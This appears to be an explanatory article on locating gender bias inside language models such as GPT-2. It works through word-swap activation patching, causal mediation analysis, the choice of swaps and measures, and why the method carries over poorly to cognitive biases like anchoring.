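# Finding gender bias inside language models with word swaps, and why the method is hard to carry over to cognitive biases

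## What is being looked for, and in what kind of system

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time. It learns to do this from a vast body of human writing, and picks up grammar, facts and stereotypes, including stereotypes about gender. Researchers have measured such biases for years, and since about 2020 some have also tried to find the parts of the network that produce them. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one word, such as "nurse" and "man", move some of the internal activity from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of how a network computes its behaviour rather than what the behaviour is.

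The example throughout is the prompt "The nurse said that", which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave to GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and about 3.1% to "he", although nothing in the prompt specifies the nurse's gender. The probability of "he" divided by that of "she" is 0.14, and it would be 1 for a model with no preference. GPT-2 is tiny by 2026 standards, but it shares its basic design with current large models, and anyone can download it and inspect every number inside. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count it among the field's "model organisms", a rough counterpart to the fruit fly in biology.

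### Social bias and cognitive bias

The nurse example is a case of social bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people based on their group. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which the difference must also arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. It separates representational harms, such as stereotyping and derogatory language, from allocational harms, which are forms of discrimination. A pronoun after "The nurse said that" is at most a representational harm, though the same association could cause allocational harm in a system that ranks job applicants.

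Gallegos and colleagues also stress that "bias" is a normative word, and that much technical work leaves its norm unstated. Vig and colleagues state their norm, which is that "he" and "she" should be equally likely. Someone who thinks a model should instead reflect the actual share of women among nurses might find little bias in the same output.

A cognitive bias is a tendency for judgements to depart systematically from a stated norm. The idea comes from the psychology of human decisions. A standard example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that language models can pick up such biases from human-written documents.

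*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a test for anchoring. One prompt asks the model, as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, to choose a budget allocation for promoting a new service package on social media, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Another version is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Nobody knows the correct allocation, so the only requirement is that the 87, which a program inserted, should not affect the answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the twenty models tested averaged 0.39 on anchoring, with individual scores from −0.05 to 0.67.

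Social bias is defined by whom the output concerns and cognitive bias by which standard the judgement misses, so a single answer can show both. Malberg and colleagues include stereotyping and in-group bias among their thirty cognitive biases. In the *CogBias* benchmark, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count it as a cognitive bias when a model reads an ambiguous story about people from different groups and gives the stereotyped answer instead of the correct one, "Cannot be determined". *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) uses errors known from psychology to test for gender and race bias. One of them is representativeness, the habit of judging a case by its resemblance to a type. In those tests, the models' choices exceeded the baseline rate by 11.1% to 28.3%. GPT-2's "she" could also be described as an error of representativeness.

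The distinction still matters because the experiments differ. An experimenter can often change the gender in a sentence by swapping one word, but the trigger in the anchoring test is a whole extra question.

### How a transformer gets from four words to a probability

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In "The nurse said that", each word is one token. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, and in the smallest GPT-2 it has 768 entries. The model adds information about each token's position to its embedding, so it starts with four vectors, one for each word.

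Each of these vectors is the start of a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest 48. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), and each block computes a new vector from the current sum and adds it on. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector at any position after the last layer is therefore

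final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

with one attention output and one MLP output per layer. A later block cannot erase what an earlier one wrote, but it can cancel it by adding the opposite. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, compare the residual stream to a shared memory and point to the additive structure as the property that lets researchers break a prediction down into the contributions of single parts.

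An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights, adding up to 1, over that position and the earlier ones. It then mixes information from those positions in these proportions, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the running sum. Half of a head's parameters determine where the information comes from, and the other half determine what gets passed on.

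The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "that", which initially contains no information about "nurse". For "nurse" to make "she" more likely than "he", one or more attention heads must move information from the second position to the fourth, either directly or through "said".

The MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider layer of units called neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, and projects the result back down. A neuron's input weights determine which pattern activates it, and its output weights form the vector it adds to the running sum when active. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often treat the block as a store of keys and values, where the pattern is the key and the added vector is the value. On this view, an MLP block at the position of "nurse" could add associations with nurses, and a head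 in a later layer could copy them to the position of "that".

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP block. A component's activation is its numerical output on a given prompt. Activations change with the prompt while a trained model's parameters stay fixed, and the experiments in this field act on the activations.

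At the end, GPT-2 uses its embedding table a second time. It multiplies the final vector at "that" by the table and obtains a raw score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(she) = exp(logit of "she") / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The total is the same for "she" and "he", so it cancels when one divides their probabilities. The logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" therefore equals the natural logarithm of p(she)/p(he). For the nurse prompt, the ratio is 22.4/3.1, or about 7.2, so the logits differ by about 2.

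Because the final vector is a sum, that difference of 2 is also a sum if the last rescaling step is held fixed. Each head and each MLP block adds a little in favour of "she" or "he". We can therefore ask precisely which components produce the preference, but their direct contributions are not enough to answer the question. A head in layer 4 may add almost nothing to either pronoun directly and still supply the information that a block in layer 9 uses to favour "she".

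### Why researchers look inside

Most of what we know about bias in language models comes from output tests, which compare a model's answers across prompts. These tests are cheap and can cover many cases. Malberg and colleagues generated 30,000 test cases, ran them on twenty models, and paid $793.55 in model access fees. Such tests provide good evidence that a bias exists and of how large it is.

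A model's outputs are poor evidence of what produces a bias. Barez and colleagues emphasise that two models with identical outputs may carry out quite different computations. GPT-2's preference for "she" might already be present in the embedding of "nurse", or it might arise in the middle layers, where the model combines "nurse" with the words around it. Swapping the word and comparing outputs would confirm that the word matters in both cases, but a repair aimed at the embedding would work only in the first case. Huang and colleagues have a similar worry that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a cognitive bias that is a stable feature of the model's computation from mere sensitivity to the wording of a prompt.

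One way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. A researcher could collect the activations at the word "that" for hundreds of occupations and train a probe to tell the stereotypically female ones from the stereotypically male ones. If the probe succeeds nearly every time, the information is present at that position. But it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later component, or the probe may rely on something correlated with the stereotype, such as how common the words are.

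Experiments have found this gap between presence and use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case from vision transformers, which process images, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes read the number of objects very accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activations flipped the answer. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had detected and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the model's task depends on that information. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses, which then need a causal test.

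The causal test is an intervention in which the experimenter changes the activation of one component during a run, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and reads the new logits. With the nurse prompt, the experimenter could record what a particular head outputs on "The man said that" and insert that output into the run on "The nurse said that". If "he" gains on "she", the model's prediction depends on that head's output. Vig and colleagues point out that the experimenter can produce both outcomes for the same sentence, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug.

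Interventions also have limits. A component may matter even if changing it leaves the output the same, because another component may carry the same information. When the output does change, the experimenter knows that the activation has an influence, but not what it represents. Barez and colleagues regard a successful intervention as a much weaker result than identifying a mechanism, and much of the research on gender bias is an attempt to move from successful interventions to identified mechanisms.

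Two questions remain, the first of which is what a gender swap can establish about a model. Suppose researchers exchange "nurse" for "man" and find a few components that shift the prediction from "she" to "he". Those components could be the source of a stereotype, or the model could need them for any sentence about a woman or a man, and an intervention may well give the same result in both cases. The second question is whether the procedure works for cognitive biases such as anchoring and framing, where there is often no single word to exchange. Some researchers have tried it with partial success, so the claim that the method carries over badly can be tested against evidence.

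## Choosing the words to swap and the number to measure

To trace a gender bias through a network, researchers must first choose a swap and a measure. The swap is the controlled change that turns the original prompt into the counterfactual prompt. The measure is the number that represents the model's preference on each prompt. Both choices limit what researchers can conclude from later findings about heads or neurons.

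### The swaps in use

Vig and colleagues mostly replace a profession with a noun that is gendered by definition. "The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that", and "The doctor said that" becomes "The woman said that". The new noun always goes against the stereotype. They built 2,873 prompts from 169 professions and 17 sentence openings, including "The nurse cried because" and "The nurse was promoted because". Several later studies reuse this collection, the Professions dataset. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam, Beloch and colleagues used 299 professions and 5,083 sentences. They explain that the swap is useful because it maximises the change in the predicted pronoun, which makes the important components easier to find.

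The swap leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, but it both removes the profession and adds a definite gender. Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, avoid adding a definite gender by swapping one profession for another. They chose "wrestler" as stereotypically male and "nanny" as stereotypically female, and inserted the activations from these words into runs on other professions, using Llama and Mistral models with seven to eight billion parameters. Both words are gendered only by stereotype, so a shift from "she" to "he" cannot come from a word's definition. But wrestlers and nannies also differ in many other ways, and the swap changes all of them.

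A pronoun swap changes one word and keeps the professions the same. Vig and colleagues used it with Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences that test how software decides whom a pronoun refers to. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Changing the final "she" to "he" should make "was screaming" more likely if the model associates nurses with women and farmers with men. Each Winobias sentence names two professions with opposite stereotypes, while a Winogender sentence has one profession and one other participant. Vig and colleagues had no gender statistics for these participants, so they assumed that each had the opposite stereotype to the profession in the sentence.

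Some researchers remove the gender cue instead of reversing it. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) replaces "doctor" with "xyz" in the sentence "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". This keeps the grammar and introduces no gender, but "xyz" rarely if ever appears in training text as a noun for a person, so part of any change in the model's output may come from the unfamiliar wording. As an alternative, the paper replaces "doctor" with "broadcaster", the profession for which its models' predictions were most gender-neutral. The Professions dataset, which relies on crowdsourced ratings, lists "broadcaster" as stereotypically male, so a word can be neutral for a model but not for people. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) faces the same choice outside gender and compares a placeholder with a swap of "we" for "they".

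Finally, an experimenter can keep the profession and change a gender cue beside it. The cue might be the word "male" or "female" before "nurse", or the first name at the top of an otherwise unchanged CV. A first name can also suggest age, ethnicity and social class, so results from a single pair of names are weak evidence of gender bias.

### When the answer should change and when it should not

Suppose a model scores a CV for a nursing job, and the experimenter changes the name from John to Mary. The qualifications are the same, so the score should be too. As in the anchoring test, the experimenter can detect an error without knowing the correct answer. This invariance test follows the principle of counterfactual fairness, which Vig and colleagues say requires that changes to a sensitive attribute such as gender not influence a model's predictions.

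The swap from "nurse" to "man", by contrast, should produce a large change in a competent model. The speaker is now a man, so "he" is the natural pronoun if the sentence goes on to talk about him, and a model that still preferred "she" would be making a mistake. This is an expected-change test. It can show that the predicted pronoun depends on the noun, and it gives the experimenter a strong contrast for tracing how information about gender moves through the model. It cannot show that the model treats anyone unfairly. The evidence for a stereotype is GPT-2's preference for "she" after the original prompt.

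Vig and colleagues do not always distinguish these. When discussing alternative measures, they treat "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" as "similar individuals", a term from a theory of fairness in which similar people should be treated similarly. The difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts then counts as unfairness. By that standard, a fair model would favour "she" as much after "man" as after "nurse", which is hard to defend. The standard also conflicts with their own norm of equal probabilities after "nurse".

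Whether an answer should change depends on the output as well as the swap. If John becomes Mary in a CV, the model's score for the CV should stay the same, but the pronoun in the model's summary should change. The pronoun swap in the Winobias example is an invariance test, because both "she" and "he" could refer to either the nurse or the farmer. But Vig and colleagues point out that "he" might make "was caring" less likely whatever professions the sentence mentions, which would be a stereotype about men and caring rather than about nurses.

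The expected-change test is more practical for tracing a mechanism because it nearly always produces an effect. If a model passes an invariance test, there is no difference in its output to trace.

### The total effect, worked through

Vig and colleagues measure the model's preference with a ratio, which this section will call y:

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

For nurses, "he" is the anti-stereotypical pronoun and "she" the stereotypical one. The total effect of a swap is the proportional change in y:

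total effect = y(counterfactual prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

After "The man said that", GPT-2 gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. With the earlier figures for "nurse", the calculation is

y(nurse) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

y(man) = 31.5 / 2.4 ≈ 13.1

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The swap makes the ratio roughly 94 times as large. Subtracting 1 gives a swap with no influence a score of 0. The effect is "total" because it includes every route through the network. The direct and indirect effects separate the influence that passes through a chosen component from the rest.

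The same experiment looks less dramatic as a logit difference. The logit of "he" minus that of "she", which is the logarithm of y, is about −1.98 after "nurse" and 2.57 after "man". The swap changes it by 4.55. For a single prompt the two measures contain the same information, because

total effect = exp(change in logit difference) − 1

They come apart when researchers average over many prompts.

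### Ratios, logarithms and averages

A few prompts with an extreme ratio can determine the average total effect, because exponentiation stretches large values far more than small ones. Suppose the swap changes the logit difference by 2 in nine prompts and by 7 in a tenth. The total effects are then about 6.4 for each of the nine and 1,096 for the tenth. Their average is 115, which is not close to the effect for any prompt, and the tenth prompt accounts for 95% of it. The average change in the logit difference is 2.5, much closer to the typical change of 2.

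The ratio between the two pronouns' probabilities varies widely across real prompts. Vig and colleagues checked their 17 sentence openings by inserting "man" and "woman". After "man", "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she", depending on the opening. After "woman", "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he". The average total effect on the Professions dataset was 112.3 for the small GPT-2 and 225.2 for the largest, compared with 0.12 for a small GPT-2 with random parameters. The contrast with the random model is good evidence that training produces the effect. The evidence that the largest model is twice as biased as the small one is much weaker, because a few extreme prompts could account for the difference.

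The averages by type of profession also need care. For the small GPT-2, Vig and colleagues report 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones, and suggest that society views women's professions more narrowly. The two labels may be the wrong way round. An overall average of 112.3 is possible only if about 85% of the cases belong to the group labelled female, and the figures for the other four model sizes imply about 82%. Yet in the published word list, 122 of the 148 professions with a stereotype are male, which is also 82%. (This count leaves out words such as "actress", whose gender is part of the definition.)

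Choosing which examples to keep can also raise an average. For their main Winobias results, Vig and colleagues removed every example with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of the rest. In the small GPT-2, this left 87 of 160 examples and raised the average from 0.115 to 0.249; they report both figures. Judging from these counts, the swap moved the prediction against the stereotype in about 44 of the 160 examples.

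Vig and colleagues repeated their main analyses with three measures other than their ratio, and the broad pattern held, which is a reasonable answer to worries about the ratio. One of these measures was the normalised difference, which rescales the probabilities of the two pronouns to add up to 1 and then subtracts one from the other. On Winobias, the largest GPT-2 had 8.9 times the total effect of the smallest under the original measure, and 4.6 times under the normalised difference. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the measure.

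Logit differences also have a weakness, because they don't reflect how likely the pronouns are overall. If the probability of "she" stays the same and that of "he" rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, the logit difference changes by 2.3. A rise from 1% to 10% would change it by the same amount, though only this larger rise would be noticeable in generated text.

Other measures discard more information. Prakash and Lee mainly count how often an intervention reverses the order of the two pronouns. Extreme cases cannot dominate such a count, but a tiny change that crosses the midpoint counts as a success, while a large change that stops just short of it counts as a failure. Chandna and colleagues note that no measure of bias is universally accepted, and they try two. The first is the total probability of male words among the model's ten most likely next words, minus the total for female words. The second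 is the male total alone, which can rise simply because the model has become more likely to produce any gendered word.

### What a model without the stereotype would score

Consider a model that has no stereotype about nurses but knows what "man" means. After "The nurse said that", it finds "he" and "she" equally likely, so y is 1. After "The man said that", it behaves exactly like GPT-2, so y is 13.1. Its total effect is

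13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1

This model is unbiased about nurses by Vig and colleagues' norm, but its total effect is far from zero. It would score zero only if it favoured "he" 13 to 1 after "nurse", which is a strong bias in the other direction. The measure therefore mixes the stereotype about nurses with correct knowledge of the word "man".

| Measure | GPT-2 after "nurse" | GPT-2 after "man" | Effect of the swap in GPT-2 | Effect in a model with no stereotype about nurses |
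|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of "he" to "she" | 0.14 | 13.1 | 92.6 | 12.1 |
| Logit difference | −1.98 | 2.57 | 4.55 | 2.57 |
| Normalised difference | −0.76 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.86 |

The problem affects all three measures, but it is easiest to see in the logit difference. Of the 4.55 change, 2.57 comes from the model's knowledge of the word "man" and 1.98 from its preference after "nurse". More than half of the change the experimenter is tracing therefore reflects ordinary English usage. With ratios the two parts multiply, so subtracting 12.1 from 92.6 would not isolate the stereotype.

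The total effect alone can make a failed repair look successful. Suppose an intervention leaves GPT-2's preference after "nurse" unchanged but damages its knowledge of "man", so that y after "man" falls from 13.1 to 3. The total effect drops from 92.6 to about 21, although the model is as stereotyped as before and worse at English. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, built a set of prompts to expose this kind of damage.

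Swapping "nurse" for "person" or for another profession would reduce the problem, since neither replacement has a gender by definition. But the contrast would usually be smaller, and the experimenter would have to justify why the new word is a suitable comparison.

Which result counts as zero bias also depends on the norm used as a reference. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) define social bias as the divergence between observed associations and reference associations. Their framework converts the observed associations into shares and adds up their distances from the reference shares. If we consider only the two pronouns, GPT-2 gives "he" 12% and "she" 88% after "nurse". The total distance is 0.76 if the reference is 50% each, but almost zero if the reference is a hypothetical workforce in which 88% of nurses are women.

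### Tokens, frequencies and grammar

Moving activations between two runs is simplest when both prompts have the same number of tokens, because each position in one then corresponds to a position in the other. Vig and colleagues used only professions that are a single token in GPT-2, which keeps the positions aligned but favours common words. The selection also has to be redone for every model, because models split words differently. For example, "nurse" is one token in GPT-2 and several in the models that Prakash and Lee used.

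One of the models Prakash and Lee studied splits "entrepreneur" into "entrepr", "ene" and "ur". At first they replaced activations only at the last token of each profession, and in some cases the pronoun preference did not reverse. They suspected that the model was copying information from the earlier tokens. When they paired "entrepreneur" with "librarian", which has the same number of tokens, and replaced the activations at every token, the preference reversed. If they had replaced only the last token, they might have concluded that the layers they were testing did not matter. Veloso and Schütze also choose replacement nouns and names with the same number of tokens as the originals.

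Word frequency can look like bias. If "he" is more common than "she" in the training text, a model may slightly favour "he" after any noun. If this preference is constant, it raises the logit difference equally in every prompt, so it cancels out when the experimenter compares two prompts, but not when the experimenter checks whether the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she" is 1 in a single prompt.

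Adding a gender word creates a different imbalance. People often mention a nurse's gender only when they find it unexpected, so "male nurse" is a familiar phrase and "female nurse" sounds oddly specific. A model could respond to this difference in usage as well as to gender. Swapping either phrase for plain "nurse" also changes the number of tokens.

Most of these experiments allow only "he" and "she". Chintam and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces gender to a binary. Vig and colleagues tried a neutral version in which "person" replaces the profession and the pronoun is "they". The average total effects in four GPT-2 models were between 7.5 and 12.5, but the result is hard to interpret because "they" may be plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" could refer to the accountant or to a group of clients, and its probability does not distinguish the two.

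Other languages make this worse. Chapter 6 of van der Wal's doctoral thesis, *Taking a Step Back* (2026), describes a Dutch translation of the Professions prompts. The Dutch word "ze" can mean "she" or "they", so the ambiguity now affects the main comparison. The translation also leaves out 13 two-word professions. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) explains that Slovak verbs and adjectives agree with the gender of the subject. Replacing "women" with "men" can therefore force changes elsewhere in the sentence, so that the two prompts no longer differ in only one word.

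### Criticism of template-based measures

The prompts in these experiments are templates, short sentences with a slot for the word of interest. Researchers also use short test sentences to score how biased a model is. Pikuliak and colleagues examined two popular collections of these sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They tested models that fill a gap in a sentence, such as RoBERTa, rather than models that predict the next word.

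A StereoSet item gives the model a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical word for the same gap, and the score is the share of items in which the model prefers the stereotypical one. Pikuliak and colleagues object that the test has no control group. A model that prefers "lazy" to "diligent" in a sentence about women might do the same in a sentence about men. When they rewrote the gender items for the opposite gender, RoBERTa preferred the stereotypical word in 71% of the original sentences and 64% of the rewritten ones, and its preferences in the two versions correlated at 0.95 across items. Word frequency explained part of the pattern, since the stereotypical words tended to be more common. They also question treating 50% as unbiased, because a person who chose the sexist sentence half the time would hardly seem fair.

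In CrowS-Pairs, the two sentences in each pair differ in the group they mention. Negating the sentences to reverse the stereotype barely changed the average score, which went from 0.32 to 0.28 with wide margins of error. The model was apparently not responding to the meaning of the whole sentence.

Their remedy is to subtract the preference in the control sentence from the preference in the original:

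f = [log p(lazy) − log p(diligent), about women] − [log p(lazy) − log p(diligent), about men]

This has the same form as the change in logit difference between "nurse" and "man". Experiments that compare two prompts already have the kind of control that StereoSet lacks, so the criticism applies to them less directly, though it still applies to the choice of control. A sentence about men is a fair comparison for a sentence about women, but "man" is a poor comparison for "nurse" because "man" is male by definition. On the gender items of StereoSet, f averaged 0.18 with a margin of error of 0.065, so some bias remained after the correction. On a new Slovak dataset of 142 items, f was too small to distinguish from zero.

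The wording of a template can also affect the result. Pikuliak and colleagues noticed that some Slovak results reversed when they changed the tense. Veloso and Schütze asked the model Olmo about the gender of doctors. Its most likely answer was "male" when the question listed men first and "women" when it listed women first.

Bommasani and Liang give one of the two main replies to this kind of criticism. They argue that researchers can build better measures and test them as social scientists test theirs, and they propose eight criteria for validity and reliability. One of their tests checks whether a measure of gender bias in word embeddings follows trends in employment. Their own measure correlated strongly with these trends, while some older measures showed no correlation or a negative one.

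The other reply is that templates give an experimenter control that natural text does not. In ordinary sentences, the topic, grammar and length would all vary along with the profession, making it hard to attribute a change in the output to gender. Van der Wal accepts this advantage but warns that components which matter in one template may matter less in free text, and that bias benchmarks can disagree because they capture different forms of gender bias. Templates are therefore easier to defend for locating components than for scoring models. Locating a component requires a contrast that the model reliably responds to, which all 17 openings in the Professions dataset provide. Measuring how biased a model is also requires a justified reference point and a sample of sentences that resembles the model's actual use.

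## Measuring how much of the bias passes through each component

The total effect of a swap measures how far the output moves, but it doesn't show which parts of the network carry the change. To find those parts, Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through a chosen intermediate step and a part that takes other routes.

### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

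*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) explains the idea with a medical example. A drug gives some patients a headache, and patients with headaches tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The total effect on recovery therefore includes both the drug's own action and the aspirin's, and the aspirin is called the mediator.

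To isolate the natural direct effect, we would give a patient the drug but hold the aspirin at the dose this patient would have taken without the drug. A manufacturer that wanted to eliminate the headache side effect would need this number to predict how well the improved drug would work. To isolate the natural indirect effect, we would withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug, so that any change comes from the aspirin alone.

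The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, but its natural direct effect is zero, because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, the natural indirect effect is zero too. The cure comes entirely from combining the two, which statisticians call an interaction.

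### One patch, step by step

In a language model, the swap takes the place of the drug, a component's activation takes the place of the aspirin, and the ratio y of the two pronouns' probabilities is the outcome. For the swap from "nurse" to "man", Vig and colleagues define

natural direct effect = y(man prompt, component as on nurse prompt) / y(nurse prompt) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse prompt, component as on man prompt) / y(nurse prompt) − 1

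and average each over all prompts. Unlike a patient, a model can go through every condition on the same input, so the experimenter can compute both effects exactly. The procedure for the indirect effect is now known as activation patching:

1. Run GPT-2 on "The nurse said that" and read the ratio of "he" to "she", which is 0.14.
2. Run it on "The man said that" and store the activation of one component, such as the output of one attention head at the word "that".
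3. Run "The nurse said that" again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the stored one and let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Read the new ratio.

Suppose the patched run gives "he" 5% and "she" 20%. The ratio is now 0.25, so the indirect effect is 0.25 / 0.14 − 1, or about 0.8. The logit difference between the pronouns has moved by 0.59, which is 13% of the 4.55 that separates the two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this kind of measure, where 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it reproduced the whole difference between the prompts.

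The experimenter then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other component. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter reverses the patch, running the model on "The man said that" while holding the chosen head's output at its value from the nurse prompt.

### Total effects in five models

Vig and colleagues studied five versions of GPT-2. They used the 2,873 profession prompts to study neurons, and Winobias and Winogender to study attention heads. After removing sentences that did not fit the format, they had 160 examples from the Winobias development set, 130 from its test set, and 44 from Winogender. As a control, they ran a small GPT-2 with random weights.

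| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117M | 12 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82M | 6 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| Small | 117M | 12 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345M | 24 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| Large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| XL | 1,558M | 48 | 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

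On Winobias, the total effect mostly rises with model size. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases. The Winobias figures in the table come from the filtered examples, so even a model with random weights scores above zero. Without the filter, the distilled model's score falls from 0.12 to 0.012, but the models stay in the same order, so the filter did not create the trend.

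The profession prompts show no such trend. All but the largest of the five models score between 97 and 131. Results from other model families also suggest that the trend is not general. On the same prompts, the total effect was 29.6 for the base version of RoBERTa and only 1.8 for the large version.

Some evidence suggests that the measure follows real stereotypes. On the profession prompts, the logarithm of the total effect correlated with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is, at 0.35 to 0.45 depending on the model. On the other two datasets, its correlation with occupational stereotypes was only 0.17 to 0.26.

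### Ten heads and a few hundred neurons

Vig and colleagues patched each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small separately on Winobias. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. They then used a greedy search to build a group of heads, adding at each step the head that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. In the four smaller models, 6% to 8% of heads were enough on Winobias, and 4% to 5% on Winogender. In the random model, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

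These heads also attend to words that make sense for the task. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, one head in layer 5 attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, and another attends to the words just after that candidate. A head in layer 4 attends to the other candidate. In earlier work, Vig had linked the first of these heads to pronoun resolution by looking at its attention patterns.

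The other 134 heads still have some influence. Most contribute little, but many reduce the effect, and the figure for all 144 heads is the net result. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) analyse a closely related case, in which researchers patch only part of an internal state. They prove that, to a first approximation, a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. A method that selects for large effects will tend to pick such parts. They cite a learned direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%. A greedy search also selects for large effects, so a less selective method might need more than ten heads.

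In the neuron experiment, Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry of the vector at the profession's position after a given layer, rather than a unit inside an MLP block, as the word is used now. GPT-2 small has 768 of these entries per layer, or about 10,000 in total when the embeddings count as a layer.

Patching the top 4% of these entries, about 400, matched the effect of patching all of them. About 57% of those top entries were in the embeddings and the first layer, which together hold about 15% of all entries. The effects dropped sharply after the first layer and rose slightly in the middle of the network. When "person" replaced the profession and the pronoun was "they", the effects were spread much more evenly across the layers.

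The embeddings are important partly because of how the experiment is designed. The two prompts differ only in one word, so replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" turns one prompt into the other, and the patch must reproduce the total effect exactly. The embedding is what Tanyel and Ayvaz call a cut, a set of activations such that the output depends only on them and on what the two runs share. By the later layers, attention heads have already copied some of the information to "said" and "that", and a patch at the profession's position does not change those copies.

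The patterns found in GPT-2 appear only partly in other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text one token at a time, had a few heads with large effects. In BERT, which fills gaps in a sentence, whether the effects were concentrated in a few heads depended on how the researchers scored the candidate continuations. None of the five additional models showed the sharp drop in neuron effects after the embeddings, and in Transformer-XL these effects rose over the first third of the layers.

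### Why heads and neurons point to different layers

The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so their results do not conflict, even though one could conclude from them that gender bias sits in either the first layers or the middle ones.

| | Neuron experiment | Attention experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The nurse said that | The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she |
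| Swap | "nurse" to "man" | "she" to "he" |
| What the patch replaces | Entries of the vector at the profession | Attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words |
| Output | "he" against "she" | "was screaming" against "was caring" |
| Strongest effects in GPT-2 small | Embeddings and first layer | Layers 4 and 5 |

In the neuron experiment, the prompts differ at the second word, and a patch there has the most effect in early layers, before information about the difference has moved to later positions. In the attention experiment, the swapped word is the pronoun at the end. GPT-2 computes each position only from that position and earlier ones, so the activations up to "because", including those at "nurse", are identical in both runs and cannot have an indirect effect. The experiment can only detect attention from the pronoun to the words for the two people, which may depend on information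 about the sentence that the first layers have not yet computed.

The attention patch is also narrower than the one in the step-by-step example. It changes a head's attention weights but not the information the head passes on from the words it attends to. A head that attends to "nurse" equally in both runs would have no indirect effect in this experiment, even if that head were the one transmitting the stereotype.

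To compare the layers properly, an experimenter would have to patch both kinds of component on the same prompts, with the same swap and the same output.

### Do the effects add up?

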